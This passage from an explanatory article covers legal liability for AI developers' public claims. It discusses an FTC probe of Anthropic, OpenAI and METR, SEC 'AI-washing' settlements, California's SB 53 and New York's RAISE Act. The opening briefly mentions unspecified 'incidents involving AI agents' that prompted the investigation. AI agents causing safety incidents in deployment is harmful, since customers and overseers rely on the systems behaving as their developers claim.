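The FTC announced a much larger investigation on 30 September 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026), a senior official told Reuters that the investigation covered the whole industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluator METR.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands, each more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands covered marketing materials as well as security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The marketing materials could show what the companies told customers about their models, and the safety records could show whether they had grounds for those claims. On the same day, a group of states sued OpenAI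 under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also sent demands to people at other AI companies, without naming them. By 4 November, according to Infobae, the FTC had taken no formal action against Anthropic and had given no date for the testimony. An investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and the published details do not show whether the FTC doubts any particular capability claim.

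### Claims to investors

Securities law covers statements that could affect an investor's decision. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false or misleading statements about their use of AI. Delphia had said its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would succeed, but the SEC found that Delphia had no such capability. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

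In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors brought a more serious case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when people did it by hand. These cases concerned whether the advertised AI existed or did the work at all, so they give little guidance on a disputed benchmark score for a real model.

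How hard it is for investors to sue over a false claim depends partly on where the claim appears. Investors who bought shares in a public offering can generally sue the company over a material falsehood in its registration statement without proving that it intended to deceive them. For most other public statements, they have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A compute figure in Anthropic's prospectus would therefore carry more legal risk than the same figure in a post by one of its founders.

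### False statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly regulates some public claims by AI developers. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks their models pose or the steps they take to manage them. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

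California and the FTC treat honest mistakes differently. A developer does not break California's rule if it carefully tests a model, reasonably concludes that the model cannot help build a weapon, and turns out to be wrong. An advertiser that makes an unsupported claim breaks the FTC's rule even if the claim is true. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added the exception for honest mistakes while amending the bill, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

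SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. If McCandlish is right that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, statements about the risks of those models may fall outside the ban. The law does not cover ordinary capability claims. A developer that exaggerates a model's coding ability could instead face claims under advertising and securities law.

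New York's RAISE Act contains a similar ban but is not yet in force. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original law in December 2025 and the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review described an earlier version as prohibiting developers from knowingly making false statements in documents produced under the Act. The amended ban applies to all frontier developers, including smaller ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that revenue rather than compute now determines which developers count as large and have extra duties.

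Federal law could override both state laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Overriding a state law would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, not just an executive order. New York went ahead with its law after the order.

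### How liability changes what companies publish

The laws discourage different errors. Advertising law applies mainly to claims that overstate how good a product is. The European reporting duty matters most when a developer understates its compute, since a low figure can keep a model under the threshold. California's ban covers both a developer that plays down a catastrophic risk and one that invents a risk to make its model sound powerful. None of these laws does much to stop outsiders from understating what AI can do, for example in an academic paper that presents an old model's failure as a limit of AI.

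The Workado order shows that the FTC can stop one company from repeating an unsupported number. It is weaker evidence that other companies have become more careful, especially because Workado paid nothing under the order. In the 1980s, the FTC found that demanding evidence from whole industries had been costly and had brought "little or no law enforcement benefit" compared with investigating companies case by case.

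Securities law has produced some useful disclosure. Anthropic's prospectus included the compute spending that Epoch AI previously had to estimate from press reports. Curi reports that the company also warned investors that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. A company selling shares has to describe such risks, so a prospectus may contain unwelcome facts that a product announcement would leave out.

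A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, argued that the law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk gives companies an incentive to avoid the subject, especially if their honest view is unpopular. A company that never mentions catastrophic risk cannot make a false statement about it. The good-faith exception weakens this incentive, but a cautious lawyer might still advise silence, because the company could have to prove in court that its statement was reasonable. The argument is plausible, but the commenter offered no evidence that any company had stopped discussing catastrophic risk.

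In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed documents voluntarily and still received formal requests, which other developers could take as a reason to disclose less. But more than 30 companies received requests because they had not published their legally required training summaries or talked to the AI Office. A developer has more to gain from withholding information when disclosure is voluntary, as it is for most benchmark results.

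The FTC's investigation could also make evaluators' work harder. METR depends on developers for access, and developers may share less with it if they expect regulators to obtain the results. The investigation is too recent for anyone to know whether this has happened.

The FTC's rule can reward vague wording. It applies to objective claims, so "98 percent accurate" needs evidence, while "our smartest model yet" may be too vague to test. A company that writes "tests prove" must have the tests, but it needs only a reasonable basis if it makes the same claim without mentioning them. A marketing department could respond by removing the number and the test conditions, which readers need to check the claim.

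The FTC can limit the use of vague wording by pursuing what it implies, but it has to establish how customers reasonably understood the words. Requiring specific information works better. Developers above the European threshold have to give the Commission a compute estimate to two significant figures, whether or not they want to discuss it publicly. Workado has to describe its evidence whenever it makes a new claim about how well its detectors work, though it could avoid that duty by making no claims.
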